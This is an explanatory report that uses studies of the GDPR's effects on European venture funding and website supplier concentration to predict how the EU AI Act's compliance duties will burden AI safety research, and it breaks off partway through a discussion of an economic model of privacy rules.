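# What the measured effects of the GDPR predict about AI Act compliance burdens on safety research

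## The two laws, and how a law's effects are measured

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's general law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016 and has applied it since 25 May 2018. The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages, the last in August 2028. Both laws cover organisations outside Europe that serve people inside it, and the largest fines under both grow with a company's worldwide turnover.

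Economists have had eight years to measure what the GDPR did to investment, competition, new products and research. They have hardly begun to measure the AI Act's effects, since regulators could not enforce its rules for the most capable models until August 2026. The GDPR is therefore the closest precedent for predicting how much the AI Act will burden AI safety research, the study of how AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. A law's compliance burden is the money, staff time and delay it imposes, plus the work that people abandon because of it. Part of the AI Act's burden falls on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Some may also fall on the universities, nonprofits, small firms and individuals that do independent safety research on far smaller budgets.

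### What the GDPR requires

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which includes names, location data and online identifiers. "Processing" means almost anything one can do with such data, from collecting it to deleting it. The main duties fall on the "controller", the person or body that decides why and how to process the data, whether that body is a company, a university or a charity.

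Suppose a university group wants to study whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people in distress, and asks the company behind it for logs of real conversations. The group needs a legal basis, one of six grounds that make processing lawful:

- the person's consent
- a contract with the person
- a legal obligation
- someone's vital interests
- a task in the public interest
- the "legitimate interests" of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own rights outweigh them

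Conversations about health or politics belong to special categories of data, which nobody may process without a further exception.

The company collected the logs to run its service. Purpose limitation bars it from reusing or sharing them in ways incompatible with that purpose, though the GDPR relaxes this rule somewhat for research. Data minimisation limits the group to the data its question requires, so it should probably remove names and exclude conversations unrelated to distress.

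The group must also be able to prove all this. It has to keep a written record of its processing, assess in advance the impact of any work likely to pose a high risk to people, and report most data breaches to the authorities within 72 hours where feasible. The 2016 text exempts organisations with fewer than 250 staff from keeping the record, unless they process personal data more than occasionally. A five-person lab that works with chat logs every week must therefore keep the same kind of record as a corporation.

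The transfer rules apply if a colleague in the United States will see the logs. Data can flow freely to countries whose protection the European Commission, the EU's executive, considers adequate. For other countries, an organisation needs a different arrangement, such as standard contract clauses. Transfer arrangements can be ruled invalid, as Johnson recounts in *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023), a review of economic research on the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the main scheme for transfers to the United States in 2020, and in May 2023 regulators fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest GDPR penalty at the time, for processing EU users' data there.

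National data protection authorities enforce the GDPR and can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ceilings are half as high for lesser breaches. By September 2022, according to a public tracker that Johnson cites, the authorities had issued 1,279 known fines totalling €2 billion. The average fine was €1.6 million, but most were €10,000 or less, and the seven largest all went to Amazon, Meta and Google. The GDPR is far more likely to create paperwork for a small research body and make it cautious than to result in a fine, although the €20 million ceiling applies to it too.

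Very little of this is a ban. Martin and von Grafenstein, in *Innovation and the GDPR*, a critical review from February 2026, point out that almost any use of data can be legal if it has a legal basis, stays within its purpose and respects people's rights. The GDPR sets out broad principles, and each organisation has to work out how they apply to it. Few of the rules were wholly new, because the GDPR built on the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive. The main changes included much higher penalties. Studies of the GDPR therefore measure the effects of moving from an older data law to a stricter one. The AI Act has no comparable predecessor specific to AI, which is one reason not to assume that its effects will be the same size as the GDPR's.

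The GDPR itself may soon change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 (the "data omnibus"). Lawmakers split off the AI provisions and passed them first, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a law firm briefing from summer 2026. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, are still negotiating the GDPR amendments.

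### What the AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act has several layers, with outright prohibitions at the top. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, scraping face images from the internet to build recognition databases, and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The newest prohibition bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

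High-risk systems are the tier below the prohibitions. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended use is on a list that includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, run a quality management system and show that the AI system meets the rules before selling it.

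The transparency duties are lighter. Chatbot providers must ensure users know they are dealing with a machine, and developers of generative systems must mark synthetic images, sound, video and text in a machine-readable way. Few of these duties apply to minimal-risk systems.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which others can build into many products. All providers of these models have some duties, and the strictest apply to providers of the most capable models, which the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk.

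Most of the duties fall on the "provider". A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, for payment or free of charge (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the full text, 2026). "Deployers", who use an AI system in their work, have fewer duties. Depending on the infringement, fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (*AI Act User Friendly Version*, VdA's annotated edition of the law), a higher ceiling than the GDPR's.

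The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an EU amending law, changed the 2024 timetable. It postponed the high-risk rules when it came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied. The main dates are now:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties; enforcement of the model rules, including fines |
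| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; marking of synthetic content by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Full compliance for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the listed uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

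The postponement does little to help frontier developers because it does not cover their model duties. The law firm Cooley notes in its summary of the changes that the model rules and the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, stayed on their original schedule. A company that sells CV-sorting software, by contrast, gained 16 months.

### The missing standards

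In the recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), lawmakers attributed the delay to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", which arose because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Companies faced a deadline without knowing what they had to do to meet it.

Harmonised standards are supposed to settle that by translating legal requirements into concrete technical specifications. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write them. The European Commission then checks whether they reflect the law, as its *General FAQ* explains, and publishes references to those that do in the EU's Official Journal. A provider who follows a standard listed there has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities start by assuming it meets the matching requirement.

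The standards for high-risk AI systems are far behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as an exceptional package, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

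CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards, which covers the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, the two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision on it. The others were still in development a week later, including those on risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity, which cover most of what a high-risk provider has to get right.

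The European Parliament briefing reports that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not asked anyone to write such standards for general-purpose models, so there was no draft. The Commission instead points providers to the Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025 that sets out how they can meet the rules for these models. Following the code is a practical way to comply, but it does not bring a presumption of conformity.

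### Who has to comply

The GDPR applies to the handling of personal data, and almost every organisation does some of that. The AI Act applies mostly when someone places a system or model on the EU market. The marked-up text from Osborne Clarke defines this as supplying it there for the first time "in the course of a commercial activity", even at no charge.

Under the GDPR, the university in the chat log example is a controller from the day its research group receives the logs, and it must meet a controller's duties itself. Under the AI Act, the group has few duties, if any, as long as it only studies a model that somebody else has put on the market, and research exemptions narrow them further. Its position is less clear if it releases a model or tool of its own. Nobody has measured these effects, but the structure of the two laws suggests that the AI Act will burden independent researchers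 less directly than the GDPR does, and that much of its effect on them will depend on how frontier developers respond to their own duties.

### Difference-in-differences

Most economists who study the GDPR use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that the law affects with the change over the same period in a group that it does not affect. Simply comparing the years before and after a law is usually wrong because other things change as well, and this method tries to remove those other changes.

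In a hypothetical example, a new data law takes effect in the EU but not in the United States. Researchers count the new projects the average lab starts in the year before the law and the year after.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU labs | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| US labs | 8 | 10 | +2 |

A simple before-and-after comparison puts the loss at one project per lab. But US labs, with no new law, began two more projects than the year before. If EU labs would have followed the same trend, they would have gone from 10 to 12. They began 9. The estimated effect of the law is the EU change minus the US change:

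(9 − 10) − (10 − 8) = −3

The law cost the average EU lab three projects out of an expected twelve, or 25%. (The scale matters a little. If one assumes equal growth in percentages, the US rise of 25% implies 12.5 projects for the EU, and the loss comes to 28%.)

The whole result depends on the imaginary twelve, which is based on the assumptions that EU and US labs would have moved in parallel without the law and that the law didn't affect US labs. Researchers can check whether the two groups moved in parallel in earlier years, which helps, but they can never observe what EU labs would have done without the law.

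The control group is the hardest problem in measuring the GDPR's effects, because the law also affected firms outside the EU. Johnson notes that an online shop in Canada that ships to customers in the EU has to comply. Some international firms also applied their GDPR changes worldwide because one system was cheaper than two. Suppose the EU law in our example also led each US lab to drop one project. Without the law, US labs would have gone from 8 projects to 11, the expected figure for the EU would be 13, and the true loss would be four projects, not three. The estimate can also be too high. Suppose instead that one of the two extra US projects had moved there from Europe because of the law. Without the law, US labs would have reached only 9 projects and EU labs 11, so the true loss would be two. The estimate of three would count the relocated project twice, as a European loss and as part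 of the American trend.

Another shock in the same year would similarly distort the estimate. If a large European funder cut its grants just as the law began, and each EU lab lost one project as a result, the method would attribute all three lost projects to the law. Estimates of the GDPR's effects are especially vulnerable to this problem because the law began in every EU country on the same day, so researchers can't compare countries that started early with countries that started late. Some researchers instead compare organisations that the law affects to different degrees, such as hospitals that depend heavily on data and hospitals that depend on it less. Others use the same organisations a year earlier as the control group, which avoids spillovers to other countries but assumes that the two years would have been alike without the law.

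Timing can also bias the estimate. Firms had two years' notice of the GDPR, and some acted before May 2018. If EU labs had already dropped one project each in the "before" year to prepare, their real starting point was 11, they should have reached 13, and the true loss is again four. A rush to start projects ahead of the deadline would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. But in surveys that Johnson cites, a majority of firms admitted that they did not yet comply at the deadline, so a study that stops at the end of 2018 can miss later effects. A finding of no effect may only mean that firms ignored the law and regulators did not enforce it.

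The AI Act will probably be harder to study in this respect. Its duties start on several dates, and one of the most important, the start of the high-risk rules, was moved from August 2026 to December 2027 shortly before it was due. Companies that prepared for the original date have already spent money on compliance, but a future study that takes December 2027 as the start would count that money as normal spending from before the law.

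### How a law can burden research

A measured effect carries over from one law to another only if the same mechanism is at work in both. Martin and von Grafenstein describe several mechanisms by which the GDPR could hinder innovation, along with some by which it could help, such as new demand for compliance technology and greater trust among users. For research, the channels of harm to look for are these:

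- A fixed cost, such as a first legal opinion, is about the same for a three-person lab as for a large company, so it takes a much bigger share of the lab's budget.
- Researchers lose data when they can no longer obtain it, combine it or keep it, or when they receive it in a form too degraded to answer their question.
- Funding falls when investors or grant-makers expect the law to make a field more expensive or risky and put their money elsewhere.
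- Companies, hospitals and universities avoid partners when each collaboration brings legal risk that they would not face alone.
- Legal uncertainty leads people to pay for advice, wait, or give up projects that were lawful all along.

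## Venture funding for European startups

Venture capital investors buy stakes in young companies based on what they expect those companies to be worth years later, so they may react to a law long before any regulator issues a fine. Commercial databases record their deals, so economists could check within months whether the GDPR had driven money away from European startups.

### The main study

Most of the evidence comes from one group of economists. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) used Crunchbase and VentureXpert data to count the funding rounds ("deals") that technology startups closed each month between January 2014 and April 2019. They used difference-in-differences to compare EU startups first with US startups, then with startups in the rest of the world, mainly Australia, Canada, China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia and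 South Korea.

*GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, EU startups closed 26.1% fewer deals a month than they would have if they had followed the US trend. A comparison with the rest of the world gave a similar result. The effect was largest in the first six months. The law's adoption in 2016 had a much smaller effect, so most investors seem not to have reacted until the rules applied. Martin and von Grafenstein estimate that average deal size also fell by up to 33.8% relative to the United States and to earlier trends.

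Some kinds of startup lost more than the average:

- Startups that rely heavily on data closed about 31% fewer deals.
- Startups up to three years old closed 30.3% fewer.
- Early-stage deals, such as seed rounds, fell by 34%.

Consumer-facing startups lost more deals than startups that sell to businesses. Consumer-facing deals were already falling after 2016, while business-facing deals did not drop until 2018. This difference is consistent with the GDPR being a cause, because consumer products tend to handle more personal data. A separate article, *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021), reports the same pattern in first funding rounds, which fell by 22.7% for consumer-facing startups and 12.4% for business-facing ones.

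The differences between groups are fairly small, though. If data-reliant startups lost 31% of their deals and the average startup lost 26%, then startups that use little data must also have lost a large share, which is odd if a data law was the cause. The age pattern is also less tidy than the headline result. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), the working paper that preceded the article, found that deals fell by 19% for companies up to three years old and by 29.5% for companies over nine years old, with no clear effect in between. A fixed compliance cost should hurt the youngest companies most, so it can't explain the fall among the oldest.

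European startups working on privacy and data security closed 50% more deals a month after the EU announced the law, according to AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*, a trade press article that draws on an interview with Wagman. Similar startups elsewhere gained less. The increase was far too small to offset the losses in other fields.

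### Why the figures differ

Published figures for the GDPR's effect on venture funding range from 18% to more than 50%. Part of the difference is the period. For the 2018 working paper, Jia and colleagues used Crunchbase alone and had only four months of data from after the GDPR took effect. They found 17.6% fewer weekly deals, often rounded to 18%. The estimate rises to 22.8% if one leaves out May 2018, when Google, Facebook and other platforms were announcing new data rules and some investors may already have been holding back. The 26.1% in the published article comes from a longer period and a second database. (Another 18% in circulation is the fall in first funding rounds, 17.8% across all startups.)

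The working paper reports a 39.6% fall in money per deal, which overstates its own result because of an arithmetic error. It estimates the effect on the logarithm of the amount raised, so a coefficient *b* corresponds to a percentage change of e^*b* − 1. The paper makes this conversion for the number of deals, where a coefficient of −0.194 becomes −17.6%, but for money per deal it reports −0.396 as −39.6%. The correct figure is a 32.7% fall, close to the later estimate of 33.8%.

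Commentators then added their own errors. In 2018, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, said that venture capital invested in EU technology firms had fallen by "more than 50 percent". That figure combines a 17.6% fall in the number of deals with a 39.6% fall in the money per deal (0.824 × 0.604 = 0.498). But when the economists estimated total money directly, one version of their calculation gave a fall of only about a quarter. ITIF's *GDPR Reduced EU VC Investment in Technology 26 Percent* (2025) misreported the 26.1% fall in the number of deals as a fall in the amount invested. AdExchanger reported a 36% drop in investment without explaining what the number measured, and it matches neither the 26.1% fall in deals nor the 33.8% fall in deal size.

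### American investors pull back

The same group next asked which investors had withdrawn. The latest version of this work, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), uses a triple-difference design, which adds a third comparison to difference-in-differences. It compares industries more and less exposed to data rules, in Europe and the United States, before and after the GDPR.

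Invented numbers show how this works:

| Deals | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, data-heavy industries | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| Europe, other industries | 100 | 105 | +5 |
| US, data-heavy industries | 100 | 115 | +15 |
| US, other industries | 100 | 110 | +10 |

Data-heavy industries fell 15 deals behind the others in Europe and pulled 5 ahead in the United States, so the estimated effect is −15 − 5 = −20 deals. The advantage of this method is that it removes the effect of any slump that hit all European startups equally. It also removes any harm that the GDPR did to all of them equally, so the result isn't the law's total effect.

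By this method, deals with US investors but no EU investors fell by 19.2% in exposed European industries. Established US investors also became less likely to lead an investor group in such deals or to invest alone. Among the deals that went ahead, the lead investor was nearer to the startup than before.

A June 2025 draft has a different list of authors and a simpler design, but gives more detail. In it, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that deals in Europe led by US investors fell by about 21%, while those led by EU investors fell by 13%, though the second estimate was statistically weak. The average distance between a startup and its lead investor shrank by 14%. The drop in deals involving US investors eased over time, from as much as 26% in the first ten months to about 15% at the end of 2019.

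The difference between American and European investors is the best evidence that expectations matter. A startup in Berlin pays the same to comply with the GDPR whether its investor is in Munich or Boston, so compliance costs alone can't explain why the investor in Boston was more likely to leave. Jia and colleagues suggested that foreign investors know less about how local authorities will enforce a law and must spend more to find out. In their 2021 figures, deals fell by 12.1% for investors from the startup's own country, 15.8% for those from elsewhere in the EU and 22.2% for those from outside it. They also acknowledged that American investors may simply have had better opportunities at home.

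Some US investors kept funding European startups but took a smaller role. Venture investors often syndicate, or share, a deal, and the lead investor does most of the vetting. According to the June 2025 draft, US investors led fewer syndicated deals in Europe and more often joined deals led by European investors. A fund in Boston can then rely on a partner in Paris to judge whether the startup handles data lawfully.

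The size of this shift is doubtful. Jia and colleagues put the rise in the probability of a joint US-European deal at "37 percent" in their introduction and 37 percentage points in their results. *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper, repeats the percentage-point figure. That figure can't be right, because it rests on a coefficient of 0.206 in a probit model, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, and a coefficient of that size can't raise a probability by more than about 8 percentage points. Jin and colleagues no longer mention a rise in joint deals in the abstract of the latest version, but the finding that US investors stepped back from leading deals remains in the revised paper.

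Other details also changed between drafts. *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019) reported pronounced effects for repeat investments, but in the June 2025 draft the effect on repeat investments was smaller than the effect on new startups. The finding of an overall retreat is therefore more reliable than the finer breakdowns.

### Other explanations

All these estimates are relative to a trend. Martin and von Grafenstein point out that venture investment in the EU kept growing until 2021, so the economists mostly measured slower growth. According to AdExchanger's description of the data, total investment in EU startups stayed flat from 2017 to 2018 while investment in American and other startups rose by 50%, which counts as a relative fall of one third (1 − 1/1.5). The number of EU deals in the data did fall outright, by about a third according to the same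 description.

A critic therefore has to explain why investment grew so fast elsewhere, and artificial intelligence is an obvious candidate. Martin and von Grafenstein note that AI investment in the United States more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, while in Europe it stagnated or fell. They were criticizing a study of cloud computing, but the objection applies at least as well to venture capital. The economists checked that EU and US deals had moved in parallel before 2016, but that check can't detect a boom that began in the same year as the GDPR. The triple-difference design doesn't solve the problem either if AI companies are among the data-heavy ones. In the invented example, if an AI boom had produced the 5 extra deals in US data-heavy industries, the true effect would be −15 and the method would still give −20. The similar result for the rest of the world is some evidence against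 this explanation, because a purely American boom would not produce it.

If an American fund moves a deal from Berlin to Boston because of the law, the method counts the deal twice, like the relocated project in the lab example. Jia and colleagues warned in 2018 that such diversion would make their estimates too high. The later finding that US investors in particular withdrew makes diversion more likely. In an NBER graph, US investors' monthly deals in Europe fell from around 80 in 2014 to 50, while their deals at home rose from 200 to about 350. Most of that growth must have other causes, but some of it could come from money that would otherwise have gone to Europe.

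The studies also cover a short period. The main article's data end eleven months after the GDPR took effect, and the transatlantic work's data end in December 2019. The pandemic then made it hard to track the startups that lost funding. If the effect continued to shrink as it did during 2019, it may have been small by 2021. Venture investment in Europe has fallen in absolute terms since then, but none of these studies can connect that fall to the GDPR.

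Almost all the evidence also comes from the same few people. Wagman acknowledged support from an institute called Data Catalyst in 2018, as did Wagman and Jia in 2025. This doesn't make the results wrong, and *Marketing Science* has posted the replication files for the 2021 article. But a replication by an unconnected team would be more useful than another paper from the same group.

Even if the estimates are correct, they explain little of Europe's weakness in venture capital. The June 2025 draft estimates that the GDPR cost the EU about $1.6 billion a year in deals involving US investors, using a coefficient significant only at the 10% level. ITIF puts the total gap between US and EU venture investment from 2015 to 2024 at $1.21 trillion, or about $121 billion a year. The estimated GDPR loss is a little over 1% of that gap. The estimate leaves out deals among Europeans and any deals missing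 from the databases, but losses on those deals would have to be very large for the GDPR to explain much of the gap.

The GDPR probably did reduce venture deals in Europe for a year or more, mainly by making American investors cautious about young companies. The 26.1% figure is better read as an upper estimate than a central one, since an AI boom or diversion would inflate it.

### What carries over to safety research

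Within AI safety research, startups are the most exposed to this mechanism, such as small companies that sell tests or monitoring tools for AI models. A new European company of this kind seeking its first money from an American fund resembles the startups that lost the most deals after 2018. If investors find the AI Act hard to interpret, US funds can be expected to hold back from early rounds in Europe or wait for a European investor to lead. The evidence for the mechanism is moderate, but the evidence for any particular percentage is weak, and Jia and colleagues cautioned against applying their results to other laws.

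The drop in venture funding that followed the GDPR eased within about a year and a half, which suggests that investors learned what the law meant in practice. They may take longer to learn this for the AI Act, because most of the technical standards for high-risk systems are unfinished and lawmakers have already moved the deadlines once. This prediction applies only to startups whose products, or whose customers' products, fall under the high-risk rules.

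The AI Act could also lead to more venture funding for some safety startups. Privacy and security companies gained deals because the GDPR created customers for them, and the AI Act could do the same for companies that test models or document risks. The companies that benefit might not be European, since Martin and von Grafenstein found that US firms came to dominate the market for GDPR compliance software.

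A fall in venture capital of the size estimated in the June 2025 draft would leave most academic and nonprofit safety research untouched, because universities and nonprofits rely mainly on grants. A foundation that pays a nonprofit to test AI models doesn't expect a financial return. The AI Act could still affect grants in other ways, for example if funders worry about legal risk, but the venture studies offer no evidence on this. The June 2025 draft's data even exclude deals by government and university-affiliated investors.

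None of these studies measures the effect of the AI Act, because their data end more than a year before the Commission proposed it in April 2021. The AI boom would be a much bigger problem for a later study, because ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the proposal and set off a surge of investment centred on American companies. A plain comparison of EU and US funding since 2021 would wrongly attribute much of the resulting gap to the AI Act, so estimates based only on that gap deserve little weight. A sound study would have to compare companies within Europe that the law affects to different degrees.

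## Website suppliers and market concentration

The GDPR also made businesses more careful about which other companies they shared personal data with. This is clearest on websites. A news site typically uses different suppliers to sell its advertising space, count its visitors, host its videos and provide the buttons for sharing an article. When someone opens a page, their browser contacts these suppliers' servers and often passes on data that can identify the visitor. Researchers can record these contacts, so they can see which websites use which suppliers without asking either.

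In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022, published in *Management Science* in 2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied 27,303 websites, taken from the 2,000 most visited in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Using a connection that made it look like a visitor in France, their software opened each homepage just before the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and 13 more times up to December.

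The average website used 14.5 suppliers before the deadline and 12.4 a week later, a fall of about 15%. Three quarters of the fall came between the scan on 23–24 May and the next one on 25–28 May, so most websites had waited until the last moment. This timing is the best evidence that the GDPR caused the fall. Websites outside the EU were changing too, so the study had no clean control group and could only compare results before and after the deadline. That comparison is fairly reliable over one week, when little else changes, but much less reliable over six months.

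### The concentration index

When websites use fewer suppliers, large suppliers don't necessarily gain market share. If every supplier lost 15% of its customers, the market would shrink but market shares would stay the same. To find out who lost most, Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to assess mergers. The index is the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market with many tiny suppliers scores close to zero.

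In an invented market with four suppliers, customers respond to a new law by dropping mainly the two smallest:

| Supplier | Customers before | Share | Share squared | Customers after | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40% | 1,600 | 36 | 45% | 2,025 |
| B | 30 | 30% | 900 | 28 | 35% | 1,225 |
| C | 20 | 20% | 400 | 12 | 15% | 225 |
| D | 10 | 10% | 100 | 4 | 5% | 25 |
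| Total | 100 | 100% | **3,000** | 80 | 100% | **3,500** |

The index rises by 17%, even though A and B have also lost customers.

In the real data, the index for all website suppliers also rose 17% in the first week, from 146 to 171. The relative increase was large, but the index remained far below 2,500 points, the level above which US guidelines at the time called a market highly concentrated. The 25-point rise was also well below the 100 points at which regulators looked closely at a merger. The overall index is low partly because it combines very different services and counts each Google product as a separate supplier. Some individual categories were already highly concentrated and gained more points. The index for audience measurement, for example, rose from 4,116 to 4,355.

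The main categories changed as follows:

| Type of supplier | Suppliers per site before | Suppliers after 1 week | Suppliers in December 2018 | Index after 1 week | Index in December 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | 4.39 | −24.1% | −6.3% | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1.78 | −9.7% | +5.0% | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 1.25 | −10.9% | −1.6% | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 0.79 | −11.5% | −3.2% | +3.8% | −3.6% |
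| Privacy compliance | 0.02 | +22.9% | +123.6% | +4.9% | +56.5% |
| All suppliers | 14.54 | −14.4% | +0.3% | +17.3% | +0.6% |

(The fall for all suppliers differs slightly from the 15% above because the authors calculated it in more than one way.)

### Why websites kept the largest suppliers

The study's design largely rules out the possibility that concentration rose because visitors agreed to share data with Google and refused companies they had never heard of. The software never clicked on anything, so it recorded the suppliers that a page contacted before the visitor had answered any consent request, and refusals could not have lowered those counts.

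Consent could still have mattered indirectly, if websites dropped obscure suppliers to make their consent notices look less alarming. To test this, Johnson and colleagues compared websites with and without a ready-made tool for cookie or consent notices. The index rose by 25 points in both groups (19.8% and 16.5%). They also cite an August 2018 survey of 1,000 popular EU sites, none of which listed its suppliers on the first consent screen. But Irish and Dutch regulators said that contacting suppliers before getting consent broke the GDPR. If websites had obeyed that rule, visitors' refusals might have mattered more.

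Few suppliers left Europe voluntarily. The largest one to disappear completely from sites with mostly EU visitors had been on only 101 of those sites.

The remaining explanation is the websites' own choices. Among websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one of the two, 98.9% kept Google. In the same situation with Facebook and another social media supplier, 87.2% kept Facebook. Without these two companies, the concentration index would have fallen by 6%. Both still lost business in absolute terms, and the share of websites using Google's advertising platform fell from 63% to 57%.

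Legal risk seems to have influenced these choices. The index rose by 19% among suppliers that probably handled personal data and by only 6% among the rest. Websites with a small share of EU visitors also cut about twice as many suppliers as websites with mostly EU visitors. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the first group was more cautious because a website that earns little in Europe still risks a GDPR fine of 4% of its worldwide turnover.

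The reason websites' caution benefited Google is less clear. Websites may have expected a large supplier to comply better, or they may have kept the better product, and the data can't show which. Convenience is an unlikely reason, because in 2018 Google and Facebook had not joined the industry's shared system for passing on visitors' consent choices, so using them took more work.

### The rebound

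By December 2018 the average website had as many suppliers as before the GDPR, and the overall concentration index was less than 1% above its old level. But in advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, websites still used 6% fewer suppliers and the market was still 6% more concentrated. The abstract of the published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, reports the same pattern.

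The recovery was probably a little weaker than it looks. The number of suppliers per website had grown about 6% in the year before the GDPR, and at that rate the average would have reached about 15 by December. Many small suppliers may also have gained nothing from the recovery. Only a third of the links that websites cut in the first week had returned by the end of the year, so most of the growth came from new links with other suppliers.

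The study explains only part of the rebound. Websites that adopted consent tools added some suppliers back, but this accounts for 1.4% of the rebound. The earlier growth trend accounts for perhaps a fifth. The study suggests that weak enforcement may also have played a role. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, when the French authority fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies, the small files that websites use to recognise a visitor's browser.

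Two later episodes support this suspicion. In autumn 2020 the advertising industry introduced a stricter consent framework, and in spring 2021 the French authority set a deadline for complying with its cookie rules. Both times, websites again cut suppliers and the market became more concentrated. These are also simple before-and-after comparisons, but with 2018 they make three occasions on which legal pressure hurt small suppliers most.

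### A second study with a much smaller effect

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed 110,706 websites from a year before the GDPR until six months after it. The longer period let them allow for the upward trend. They counted the outside domains that each website contacted, and sorted the websites by where their owners and visitors were:

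| | Visitors in the EU | Visitors elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Owner in the EU | −7.6% | −4.9% |
| Owner elsewhere | −4.5% | −2.2% |

The GDPR does not apply to websites outside the EU when their visitors are also outside the EU, yet these sites cut their contacts with suppliers by 2.2%. Lawyers call this spillover the "Brussels effect". One possible reason is the savings from running one system worldwide. Peukert and colleagues suggest that some owners also expected similar laws at home or wanted to keep the option of entering the EU market. As a check, they looked at piracy websites, which have little reason to obey a data law, and found no significant change.

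Because of this spillover, a difference-in-differences study that used the unregulated sites as its control group would estimate the effect on purely European sites at about 5.4%, not 7.6%.

Peukert and colleagues found that the concentration index rose by only 1.7%, from a base of 951, while Johnson and colleagues estimated a 17% increase in concentration. The studies also differ on Google's market share, which rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7% in the first study and by 3.1 points, from 28.8% to 31.9%, in the second. Counting Google as a single company, as Peukert and colleagues did, would raise the 17% estimate to about 22%, so the way the studies counted Google doesn't explain the difference.

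The more likely reason for the gap is that the two studies used data collected from different places. Peukert and colleagues used a public archive whose computers visit websites from California, so they mostly saw what websites showed to Americans. Johnson and colleagues saw what websites showed to a visitor in France. The 17% is therefore probably the better estimate of the initial effect on the web that Europeans used, and the 1.7% is closer to the spillover outside Europe. Even in the study with the smaller estimate, Google gained 1.4 percentage points of market share in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, the categories that depend most on personal data, while it lost share in video players and content delivery.

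The studies also differ on which websites changed most. Peukert and colleagues found that less popular sites made most of the cuts. Johnson and colleagues found deeper cuts among popular sites, but they counted suppliers, and popular sites had more to cut. Both studies found that the GDPR was harder on small suppliers, but it remains uncertain whether it was also harder on small websites.

Peukert and colleagues offer a legal explanation for why websites preferred large suppliers. Under the GDPR, a website can be jointly responsible for a supplier's violations, and visitors can sue it for damages. A website that can't judge how risky each supplier is would be safest using fewer of them and preferring those with the resources to survive a legal dispute. This explanation fits the data, but neither team asked websites why they chose their suppliers.

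### What an earlier theory got right

Economists had predicted that privacy rules would favour large firms. The best-known argument is in *Privacy Regulation and Market Structure* (Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker, 2015), which models a rule that makes every firm ask its users for consent. In the model, each request annoys users equally, whether the firm offers a lot or a little.

An example based on the model in the 2011 working paper by Campbell and colleagues shows how this can keep a small firm out of the market. A general news site covers all of a reader's interests at a quality of 8. A celebrity news site would cover a fifth of them at a quality of 10. Each consent request reduces the reader's benefit by 1 because it takes time and is annoying.

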